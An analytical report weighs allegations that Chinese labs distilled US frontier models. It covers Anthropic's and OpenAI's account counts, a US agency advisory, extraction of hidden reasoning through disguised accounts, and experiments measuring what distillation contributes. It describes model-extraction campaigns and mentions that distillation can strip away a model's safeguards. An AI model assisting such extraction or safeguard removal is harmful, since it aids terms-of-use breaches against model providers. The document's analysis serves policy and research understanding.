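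In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, combined the February and June disclosures into a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. The figures for the four companies add up to 45.35 million exchanges. SCSP's total is lower because it uses Anthropic's rounded February figure of "over 16 million", while the February figures for three of the companies add up to 16.55 million.

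DeepSeek, the company most often accused of copying, accounts for about 150,000 exchanges, or 0.3% of that total. Alibaba's campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days, so it passed DeepSeek's entire recorded total roughly every six hours. Anthropic's records therefore give little support to the idea that DeepSeek depended on Claude. They do not clear DeepSeek of copying, however, because Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, and OpenAI's separate accusations concern GPT. Even 150,000 exchanges is not a trivial number for post-training, since DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples.

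### How reliable the counts are

Anthropic said it had attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. If so, the attribution is probably right. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and SCSP warns that the counts are Anthropic's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

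OpenAI's evidence against Moonshot has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, posted on 30 September, describes attempts since early July to extract the reasoning that its models normally hide from users. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports 16,000 requests across 4,000 accounts. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that it offered no hard evidence for the link.

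Disguised access alone is not a reliable sign of distillation, because a programmer in China who wants Claude's help with ordinary work also has to hide where the request comes from. Anthropic says it can tell the difference because distillers send huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few abilities. That test is sensible, but outsiders can't estimate how many ordinary users it mistakes for distillers without seeing the logs.

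Some of a company's exchanges may never have become training data. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI reports that MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development. Such use could have made its engineers faster without being distillation.

The MiniMax case nevertheless provides the best evidence that a firm used Claude's answers in training. Anthropic found the campaign while MiniMax was still training the model the campaign was meant to improve, and the timing matched the company's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which strongly suggests that it valued the answers. The logs can't show how much the answers improved its model.

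Anthropic claims that the rapid advances of these Chinese labs depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has an interest in that conclusion, because it competes with these labs and argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls. Its logs are good evidence of how much text Chinese companies collected, but they don't show what those companies could have built without it.

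### The American government's case

The White House made its accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also warned that distillation could strip away a model's safeguards. A week earlier, according to ASIS International, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had found that Chinese users kept access to American models even after the companies tightened controls. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*).

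The most detailed official document is the advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September. In it, the agencies accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They also link some of the allegedly stolen answers to particular products. For example, they write that Moonshot used "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

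The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak because a company can send millions of requests and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers. Billions of tokens is also little compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3, although post-training needs far less data and a good example matters more there. The agencies write that distillers see "significantly shorter AI development timelines", without estimating how many months are saved.

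The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed in September, months after the original V3 and R1 came out. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek issued later in 2025, but neither American model was on sale by the middle of that year. The agencies may simply have the dates or product names wrong and still have solid evidence that DeepSeek queried all twelve models. But the list can't be right as written, and it is poor evidence about how DeepSeek made the original R1.

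The list for Moonshot is also too broad because it includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published. Moonshot could have downloaded that model and run it on its own computers without disguising anything.

An American official went further in a Reuters investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), saying Washington believes that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

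The timing favours the second view, at least for the years up to early 2025. SCSP reproduces a chart based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of model ability. The gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the distillation they describe, and the widening came after it began. Earlier campaigns may have gone unrecorded, and the values are approximate because SCSP read them off the chart by eye. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineering gains were real and that the convergence does not show what caused it.

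### Whether the Chinese state was involved

The agencies allege only that Beijing was probably aware of the distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* paraphrases this to mean that Chinese leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it. Any government that followed the news would have known of the accusations by early 2025.

Chinese documents offer some evidence that does not depend on the accusers' logs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the government documents contained no instructions to distil American models. Developers everywhere use distillation, so encouraging it is much less than ordering a company to break into an American service.

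Chinese researchers also confirm in their own papers that they train on American models' answers. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples, which it used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. These fairly modest projects establish that the practice is common, but not how much it contributed to the companies' best models.

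State involvement is clearest in military research. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) describes an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patent applications, in which institutions linked to the Chinese military used American models' outputs to train systems for defence. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, drew similar conclusions from dozens of papers. This work is a security concern, but the researchers published it, and they were adapting models for particular uses. Such adaptation would do little to narrow the gap between China's best general model and America's.

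### Theft, breach of terms or ordinary practice

American officials increasingly call distillation theft. Toner (2026), a researcher on US-China competition and former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models, but described this as a breach of the terms of use. Toner's description is closer to the records, which document false accounts and broken contracts. OpenAI said that even the people who extracted its models' reasoning did not break its encryption or get into a database.

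China's government rejects both descriptions. Chen and Li report that after the advisory, the commerce ministry accused Washington of a double standard and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who attributed China's AI development to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the White House memorandum as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

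In private, Chinese officials seem to have been a little more flexible. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard but said it was open to acting against any real theft. It made no concrete commitments.

The charge of a double standard has some merit. Authors, artists and publishers are suing American AI companies for allegedly training on their work without permission, which makes it harder to argue that learning from someone else's text is theft in itself.

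American law has not settled the question either. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation. Just Security has argued that the government should use powers it already has, starting with trade blacklists and sanctions. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the government had not blacklisted any Chinese model company for distillation.

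Kevin Xu, who writes the Interconnected blog, offers the commercial explanation that independent Chinese labs distil because they lack training data. This fits DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, none of which has a large technology group's stock of data. It fits Alibaba less well, since it is one of China's largest technology companies and ran the biggest single campaign in Anthropic's disclosures. But a model can't learn to repair software from online shopping records, so even Alibaba may be short of the worked examples that Claude can supply. If Xu is right, distillation saves Chinese companies the time and money they would otherwise spend paying people to write training data or generating it with their own models.

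### Delays after the American companies tightened access

In November 2026, people close to the Chinese companies began to provide evidence about that gain. Z.AI missed its planned release that month of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in an article carried by The Business Times, that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay. A person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed its work too, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

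These accounts are anonymous, but the sources were not making a case for American policy, and they describe what happened when distillation became harder. The accounts suggest that distillation saves time. The known effect on Z.AI was modest. It had still hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, a delay of a month or two, and safeguards were only part of the reason. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, and it says a new design lets that model match others three or four times as large.

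Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. This could push GLM-5.5 into 2027, so any longer delay would not be due to the safeguards alone. Moonshot's delay, by contrast, may understate how much distillation helps it, because the company has lost some access to its preferred models but is still distilling.

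## How much distillation improves a model

The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot suggest that distillation saves time, but neither the delays nor Anthropic's logs show how much it improves a model. Researchers can measure the improvement more directly by training a model on a stronger model's answers and comparing it with one trained without them.

### Where a stronger model's answers enter training

To distil another model, a developer usually collects problems, has that model (the teacher) solve them with the reasoning written out, discards the bad solutions and fine-tunes its own model (the student) on the rest. The student learns to predict each token of a solution from the tokens before it.

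Nathan Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, places this step early in post-training or in mid-training. Mid-training comes just before post-training and uses smaller amounts of carefully chosen text. Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, says datasets for this step have typically contained about a million prompts.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which a model learns nothing from problems it always fails. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1.6%. If worked examples raise its success rate to 5% per attempt, that chance rises to 56%. A few good examples can therefore make many more problems useful for training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of post-training methods,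 calls worked examples essential when a model doesn't know a task or can't produce enough correct attempts.

### Why reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful attempts more likely and its failures less likely, so it needs attempts that the model would make. A teacher's solution may contain steps that the student would almost never take, and it doesn't show which of the student's habits lead to mistakes. Developers can mix in some of the teacher's solutions to problems that the student always fails, if they correct for how unlikely the student was to write them, but most attempts still have to come from the student.

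This limits how much a distiller can save. According to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and another company's model can't generate them. A Chinese company still needs its own chips, its own training problems and the software to run thousands of attempts at once.

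A stronger model can also help by grading answers or writing tests for code. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning. Lambert disagrees, saying that model graders are too unreliable to help much and that the strongest American models are too expensive to use this way. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader, but Lambert thinks the number of samples was too small to matter much.

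### What Qwen models learned from R1

DeepSeek ran the best-known distillation experiment on its own model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company fine-tuned four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, with no reinforcement learning afterward. For comparison, it trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps.

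| Model | AIME 2024, % | MATH-500, % | GPQA Diamond, % | LiveCodeBench, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

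The distilled 32B model came within about seven points of DeepSeek's R1 on AIME and beat a 32B model trained only with reinforcement learning by almost 26 points. For a company with a mediocre reasoning model and access to a good one, distillation offers a large and cheap improvement.

The benefit to smaller students can be uneven. Even the 1.5B model beat GPT-4o on AIME, where GPT-4o scored 9.3%, but it did much worse on graduate-level science (33.8% against 49.9%) and on programming. R1's examples seem to have taught it how to work through competition problems without giving it the broad knowledge of a larger model.

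DeepSeek's comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of distillation over reinforcement learning, because the result depends on how well the developer does the reinforcement learning. *Magistral* (2025), a report from the French company Mistral, describes a similar test on a 24-billion-parameter model. Mistral trained one version on the reasoning of a larger model of its own, one by reinforcement learning alone, and one with both.

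| Test | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025, % | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, % | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, % | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |

*Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares average scores from DeepSeek's and Mistral's tests. Distillation alone beat reinforcement learning alone by 13.1 points at DeepSeek but only 1.8 at Mistral. The paper nevertheless calls distillation necessary for strong small models, which Mistral's results hardly support.

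Chinese companies do their own reinforcement learning anyway, so the best comparison for judging them is between the last two columns of Mistral's results. Adding distillation to reinforcement learning raised scores by about 5 points on AIME 2024, 11 on AIME 2025 and 9 on LiveCodeBench, but did not raise the GPQA score. Some of the gain may come from the extra stage of training. The teacher model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without worked examples from another reasoning model, so Mistral achieved these gains without an outside teacher.

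### How much of the gain survives reinforcement learning

Later training can shrink the advantage a model gains from more distillation data. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, a paper from the chip company Nvidia, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on seven sets of R1's solutions, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. Larger sets produced better models. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to several of these models, and the ones that started out stronger still finished ahead, but by much less.

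Distillation also leaves a model much room to improve through reinforcement learning. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), an earlier Nvidia paper, used reinforcement learning to raise the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's distilled 7B Qwen model by 14.5 points.

Stronger base models may benefit less from worked examples. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested models that work with both images and text. Worked examples improved the results of later reinforcement learning, but the benefit shrank as the base model became stronger and fell below 1% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. That model is small, so the result is only suggestive for frontier models.

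DeepSeek's figures fit the pattern, at least in mathematics. R1-Zero, which had no worked examples, scored 77.9% on AIME 2024. An intermediate version of R1 that began with several thousand examples scored 74.0% after its first round of reinforcement learning. But it did much better at programming, scoring 63.5% on LiveCodeBench against R1-Zero's 50.0%. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek also rewarded the intermediate version for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance.

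### The strongest model is often not the best teacher

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) found that a better model is not necessarily a better teacher, whereas access to the best American model should matter a great deal if distillation drove Chinese progress. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a set of worked examples. In most of them, they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples and tested the result.

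In one experiment, only the teacher varied. Students trained on mathematics solutions from QwQ-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model, averaged 71.6% on mathematics tests, while those trained on R1's solutions averaged 64.8%. Yet R1 itself outscored QwQ on several tests, including by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on an Indian engineering entrance exam. The choice of questions mattered even more than the choice of teacher. Students trained on the best source of programming questions scored about 17 points higher on average than students trained on the worst, even though R1 answered the questions in both cases.

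The researchers then used QwQ to build a set of 1.2 million examples. A 7B model trained on them scored 53% on AIME 2025, 15 points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. They did not study data for reinforcement learning, so their results apply only to training on worked examples.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) found that students learned more from teachers that wrote out their reasoning than from larger teachers that did not, even when the smaller teachers were less accurate. This may be one reason why a weaker model can teach well. American companies that hide their models' reasoning therefore withhold the part of the answer most useful for distillation. Lambert thinks data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on, which would explain why distillers put so much effort into extracting the reasoning.

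Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, found a limit to how much imitation helped when they built a family of fully open models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. They fine-tuned their 32-billion-parameter model on about 2.25 million prompts with worked answers, many of them written by QwQ and R1. Adding reasoning from Qwen 3 32B, a stronger model, made performance worse.

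Olmo's developers also paired each of Qwen's answers with a worse one from a tiny Qwen model and trained Olmo to prefer the better answer. This raised Olmo's AIME 2025 score from 66.2% to 70.7%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 72.5%, and a longer run raised it to 78.1%. So a stronger model's outputs can still help after plain imitation has stopped working, but getting the benefit takes research.

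### Epoch AI's estimate of the compute saved

Benchmark scores don't directly show how far distillation can make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimated this in April 2026:

1. Many Chinese companies have about a tenth of the compute of their leading American competitors. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.
2. On narrow tests, distillation can save an enormous amount. DeepSeek's Qwen students matched models that had used several times more pre-training compute on GPQA, and hundreds of times more or beyond on MATH.
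3. Across a broad range of abilities the saving is smaller. Olmo 3 and OpenAI's "mini" models suggest that it is several-fold.
4. A several-fold saving narrows a tenfold gap but probably doesn't close it.

For example, if distillation made a company's compute go three times as far, a tenfold compute disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold. If it made compute go six times as far, the disadvantage would shrink to about 1.7-fold.

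Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate in the third step is weak. It says that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with six times fewer training tokens, but Ettinger and colleagues claim only that Olmo narrowed the gap to Qwen 3 32B. The final version of Olmo beat Qwen on AIME 2025 (78.1% against 70.9%) but lost on LiveCodeBench (83.3% against 90.2%) and, by about ten points, on GPQA. Olmo's developers also improved data selection and reinforcement learning, so distillation doesn't account for the whole saving. Epoch AI therefore treats six as an upper bound on the saving from distillation in Olmo's case.

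The evidence from the mini models is indirect too. Epoch AI infers from the mini models' speed that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models did considerably worse on some benchmarks, especially tests of factual knowledge. OpenAI can also give a mini model far more information about its teacher than an outsider could get.

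DeepSeek's experiment is closer to what an outsider could do than Epoch AI suggests in its essay. Epoch says in a note that the Qwen models learned from R1's probabilities for every possible token, but DeepSeek describes only fine-tuning them on written examples. A competitor could do the same with any model whose reasoning is visible.

American companies also benefit from distillation, because they train new models on the outputs of their existing ones, including some they have not released. A method that saves every company the same share of compute leaves a tenfold gap unchanged, so distillation helps a Chinese company catch up only through the additional benefit of learning from a model better than any it could have built itself.

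### Whether MiniMax collected enough text

Distilling a reasoning model takes little data. DeepSeek trained its Qwen student models on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained more than twenty times as much from Claude, 100 billion tokens, assuming ten million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each.

Interconnects estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together, which it says could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. By comparison, Olmo 3's worked examples came to about 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, however, would have had a negligible effect on its next model.

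So MiniMax had enough text to make a difference, but not necessarily one twenty times as large as in DeepSeek's experiment. DeepSeek selected its examples carefully, whereas a count of exchanges includes bad answers. Exchanges about software can also contain long files that the user supplied, which teach the student little about how Claude works. More importantly, 4.3 billion tokens brought a small model close to R1 on particular tests, but nobody has published a figure for how many it would take to bring a large Chinese model close to the best American models in every area.

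### Why experts disagree about the effect

The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic wrote in February that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". This is plausible for a single ability that a company hasn't yet worked on. Lambert agrees that worked examples help most when a model is new to a field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. In early 2026, Interconnects considered Claude particularly valuable for distilling agentic behaviour, but expected that advantage to fade within months as other models improved.

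But Lambert thinks distillation's overall effect is shrinking. Before developers expanded reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on worked examples accounted for much more of a model's final performance. Now it is only the first step in a long process, in which the company generates and filters more data and then trains the model on its own attempts. Lambert also argues that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out too late for distilling it to have done much to improve Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.AI's GLM-5.2.

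The agencies contradict Lambert in their advisory, where they say that Moonshot used Fable 5's answers to train K3. Lambert is reasoning from the timeline, while the agencies may have seen logs showing that Moonshot collected the answers before it finished K3.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that people had overstated how much distillation helps. In his view it gives reinforcement learning a convenient starting point, and the large gains come afterwards. A company without a teacher model could have its own model attempt each problem many times, train on the best solutions and repeat. It could also pay Chinese experts to write solutions, as American companies pay experts through data suppliers such as Scale and Surge. Millidge thinks the real bottlenecks are varied training tasks and reliable automatic checks, which each company has to build for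 itself.

Millidge argues convincingly that Chinese companies could carry on without American models. R1-Zero and Mistral's larger model both learned to reason without examples from a stronger reasoning model. His argument is less convincing on how quickly those companies could progress. He says that distilling a model is vastly cheaper than paying people, and that learning from a model's own best attempts is somewhat inefficient in compute. Without distillation, companies would have to spend more money and compute, which could mean a real delay for a company short of chips.

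Lambert and Millidge both build models partly by distilling others, so they know the work well but have some interest in portraying it as ordinary. They have better evidence about how distilled data affects a model than Anthropic and the agencies, which have better information about what Chinese companies collected.

The growth rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported can be used to roughly convert compute savings into months. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a threefold saving equals about five months of growth and a sixfold saving about eight. Those would be very large gains for countries only about half a year behind. The estimates are probably too high, because they assume that distillation saves compute on everything a company does and that American companies gain nothing comparable. Interconnects doubts that anyone could easily measure the effect as a time gap.

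### An experiment that could settle the question

A company could measure the effect of distillation by training three copies of the same base model. One would learn from an American model's answers, another would learn from examples produced by the company's own models and staff, and the third would get no worked examples. All three would then go through the same reinforcement learning, with the same problems and amount of compute. The company would test them only after that, since a lead from fine-tuning may shrink during reinforcement learning. The tests would use tasks that none of the copies had trained for.

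To express the result in months, the company would keep training the second copy until it matched the first, and count the extra time and compute, including the time spent producing its own examples. The third copy would show whether worked examples were necessary, but it would exaggerate the benefit of distillation, because a real company that lost access to Claude would find a substitute.

The base model should be trained on as little AI-written text as possible, or all three copies would already have learned something from American models. The company should also repeat the test with several teachers and at several model sizes, because a result for a 7-billion-parameter model may not hold for one a hundred times larger.

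Mistral's experiment comes closest to this design, but it used the company's own model as the teacher and did not include a copy trained on substitute examples. The Chinese companies are best placed to improve on it, because they have the base models, the training records and the collected answers. An American company could run a similar test by treating one of its older models as the follower and giving it only what an outside customer could get from its newest one.

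## Published research and open-weight models as sources of Chinese AI

Chinese companies could learn much of what they needed without spying or querying an American model. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and for several years American companies continued to publish most of their important ideas about language models. Chinese developers cite this work in their technical reports, so its influence is easier to trace than that of anything they may have learned in secret.

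### What Chinese companies took from abroad

Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with developing the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more parameters, data and compute. OpenAI published a set in 2020, and Google's DeepMind published a corrected set in 2022. Developers can use them to choose the size of a large model after a series of small training runs. For their first language model, described in January 2024, DeepSeek's researchers ran their own small experiments and fitted new formulas rather than just copying the published ones.

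Chinese engineers also rely on free American software. Meta and Google created PyTorch and TensorFlow, the leading toolkits for building neural networks. Baidu and Huawei have released alternatives, but most Chinese developers still seem to prefer the American ones. MERICS, a Berlin think tank, reported in *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* that a search of Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, returned 684 results for Huawei's toolkit and more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow. *GLM-5* (2026), a paper from Z.AI, acknowledges the communities behind vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running models that were first developed at Californian universities.

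Meta's Llama models gave early Chinese developers a complete design to follow. MERICS lists Baichuan's models and 01.AI's Yi series among those that use Llama's architecture, and DeepSeek and Alibaba wrote that their first language models largely followed it. These companies used the network's layout, which fits on a page or two, but trained their own weights on their own data. In November 2023, developers noticed that Yi matched Llama's structure except for the names of two components, and 01.AI restored Llama's names. The dispute was about credit, since Meta had published the design.

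Most of Llama's parts were already public, and one, its method of recording the position of each word, came from a company in Shenzhen, China. Llama mainly helped followers by showing that this combination of parts worked at scale, so they did not have to test the alternatives.

Access to Llama cannot account for Chinese companies' later progress, because their models overtook it. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 outscored Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 16 on AIME 2024, while using about one-eleventh as many parameters for each token.

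### DeepSeek-V3, part by part

DeepSeek's researchers cite a source for most of V3's components, which makes it a good model to examine part by part. The table also shows where each source came from.

| Part of V3 | Earliest main source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | Published abroad |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Google's GShard, 2020 | Published abroad |
| Many small experts plus a shared one | DeepSeek, January 2024 | Published in China |
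| Compressed keys and values | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Published in China |
| Encoding of word positions | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen, 2021 | Published in China |
| Balancing experts with a bias | DeepSeek, August 2024 | New |
| Predicting an extra token ahead | Meta, 2024 | Published abroad, then modified |
| AdamW, the rule for updating weights | University of Freiburg, 2017 | Published abroad |
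| ZeRO, which spreads training records across chips | Microsoft, 2019 | Published abroad |
| DualPipe, which overlaps calculation and communication | DeepSeek, drawing on work from Singapore | New |
| 8-bit training of a very large model | DeepSeek, drawing on smaller published trials | New |
| YaRN, which extends a model to longer texts | Nous Research and others, 2023 | Published abroad |
| GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Published in China |
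| Choice and filtering of training data | Largely undisclosed | Unknown |

If a public source for an idea is older than V3, DeepSeek's engineers had no need to steal it, though a citation doesn't prove where they first encountered it. By this test, the foundations of V3 are mostly foreign and public, while the parts that made it unusually cheap are mostly DeepSeek's own.

Using a published idea still costs money, including for the compute to test it. Meta's researchers had trained models to predict several future tokens at once, in parallel. DeepSeek's researchers predicted the extra token in sequence instead, and tested whether the extra prediction helped by training a model of about 229 billion parameters with and without it. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 44.5% to 53.7%, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.5% to 66.6%. By a rough calculation,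 the two training runs used about 4% as much compute as the pre-training of DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek ran similar tests on other published ideas.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to espionage. DeepSeek says it raised the share of mathematics and code in V3's training data, but not how it chose or filtered the text. If DeepSeek had obtained an American company's methods for preparing training data, its list of sources would not show it.

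### How an announcement helps competitors

A company can help its competitors by announcing that something works, even if it doesn't publish the method. Suppose a developer has ten plausible ways to make a model reason, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. Trying them in random order would take 5.5 months on average. If a competitor announces success and names the general approach, the developer needs only one month. A spy who passed on the same fact a week before the announcement would have saved the developer only one more week.

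When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it named reinforcement learning as its approach, published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning, and showed that scores rose both with more training and with more time to think. It did not publish the training method itself. DeepSeek nevertheless put a preview of R1 online about ten weeks later, Alibaba released its own reasoning model the following week, and Google released one in December. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks.

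These dates make DeepSeek's speed look less suspicious, because American competitors were about as quick. They don't measure OpenAI's full lead, since OpenAI had the method before announcing it. Reuters reported on Q*, a secret reasoning project at OpenAI, in November 2023. A spy who learned the approach then could have given a Chinese company a head start of about ten months. If any company got that head start, it didn't release a reasoning model before o1.

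Biology offers a similar case in which nobody suspects espionage. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a competition to predict the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a rival system, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. According to Epoch AI, the team knew AlphaFold's general architecture but not the details of its design or training, which DeepMind published only on the day RoseTTAFold came out. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%.

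A good academic team working from an outline of AlphaFold 2 achieved most of its accuracy but fell ten points short. The gap roughly reflects what the outline left out, though part of it may have come from the team's smaller resources. After DeepMind published its paper and code, other groups, including one in Beijing, trained systems about as accurate as AlphaFold 2. The comparison probably understates how hard it is to reproduce a frontier language model, which takes far more compute.

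### After American companies stopped publishing

American companies began to withhold important details about their models in 2023. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose the architecture, training data, hardware or compute, citing competition and safety. Google and Anthropic have also kept the training of their best models largely secret. This created a rough natural experiment. If Chinese companies had depended mainly on new American papers, they should have fallen further behind, perhaps after a year or two of working through what was already public.

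They did not fall behind on that schedule. The gap on the index that SCSP charted shrank until January 2025 and then widened somewhat. *DeepSeek-V4* places DeepSeek's own model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Epoch AI describes the gap as roughly steady and tentatively attributes this to a difference in compute that hasn't changed much either.

Chinese companies evidently could keep up without a full account of how the best American models work. But the evidence is too rough to show how much they relied on earlier papers. ChatGPT's release had just set off a rush of Chinese investment, which would have narrowed the gap regardless of what American companies published. The gap could have widened in 2025 because of the chip controls or as a delayed effect of secrecy.

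American researchers also continued to publish some of their work. V4's developers trained separate specialist models and merged them with a technique called on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates answers and the specialists, acting as teachers, correct them. They credit the technique partly to Thinking Machines, an American startup founded by former OpenAI staff. They credit OpenAI for two smaller features of V4, both of which appear in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS.

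Several other channels could have made up for the missing papers. A steady gap is consistent with theft, but also with hiring, distillation or good research, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. The known distillation campaigns came too late to explain most of the narrowing. Engineers who moved from American companies may have brought unpublished methods with them.

The best-documented replacement is the research that Chinese companies began to publish for one another. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a review written in Chinese, places DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 in the same family of designs. Kimi K2 came out seven months after V3. Like V3, it picks eight experts for each token, but from 384 instead of 256.

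DeepSeek's V4 is an example of such borrowing. ByteDance's researchers had published hyper-connections, a way to widen the path that carries information from one layer of a model to the next. When DeepSeek's researchers stacked many such layers, training often became unstable. They published a fix that restricts how each layer can mix the signals, so that the signals can't keep growing as they pass through the model. V4 also uses Muon, a method for updating weights that an American researcher introduced in 2024 and Moonshot's researchers adapted to large models.

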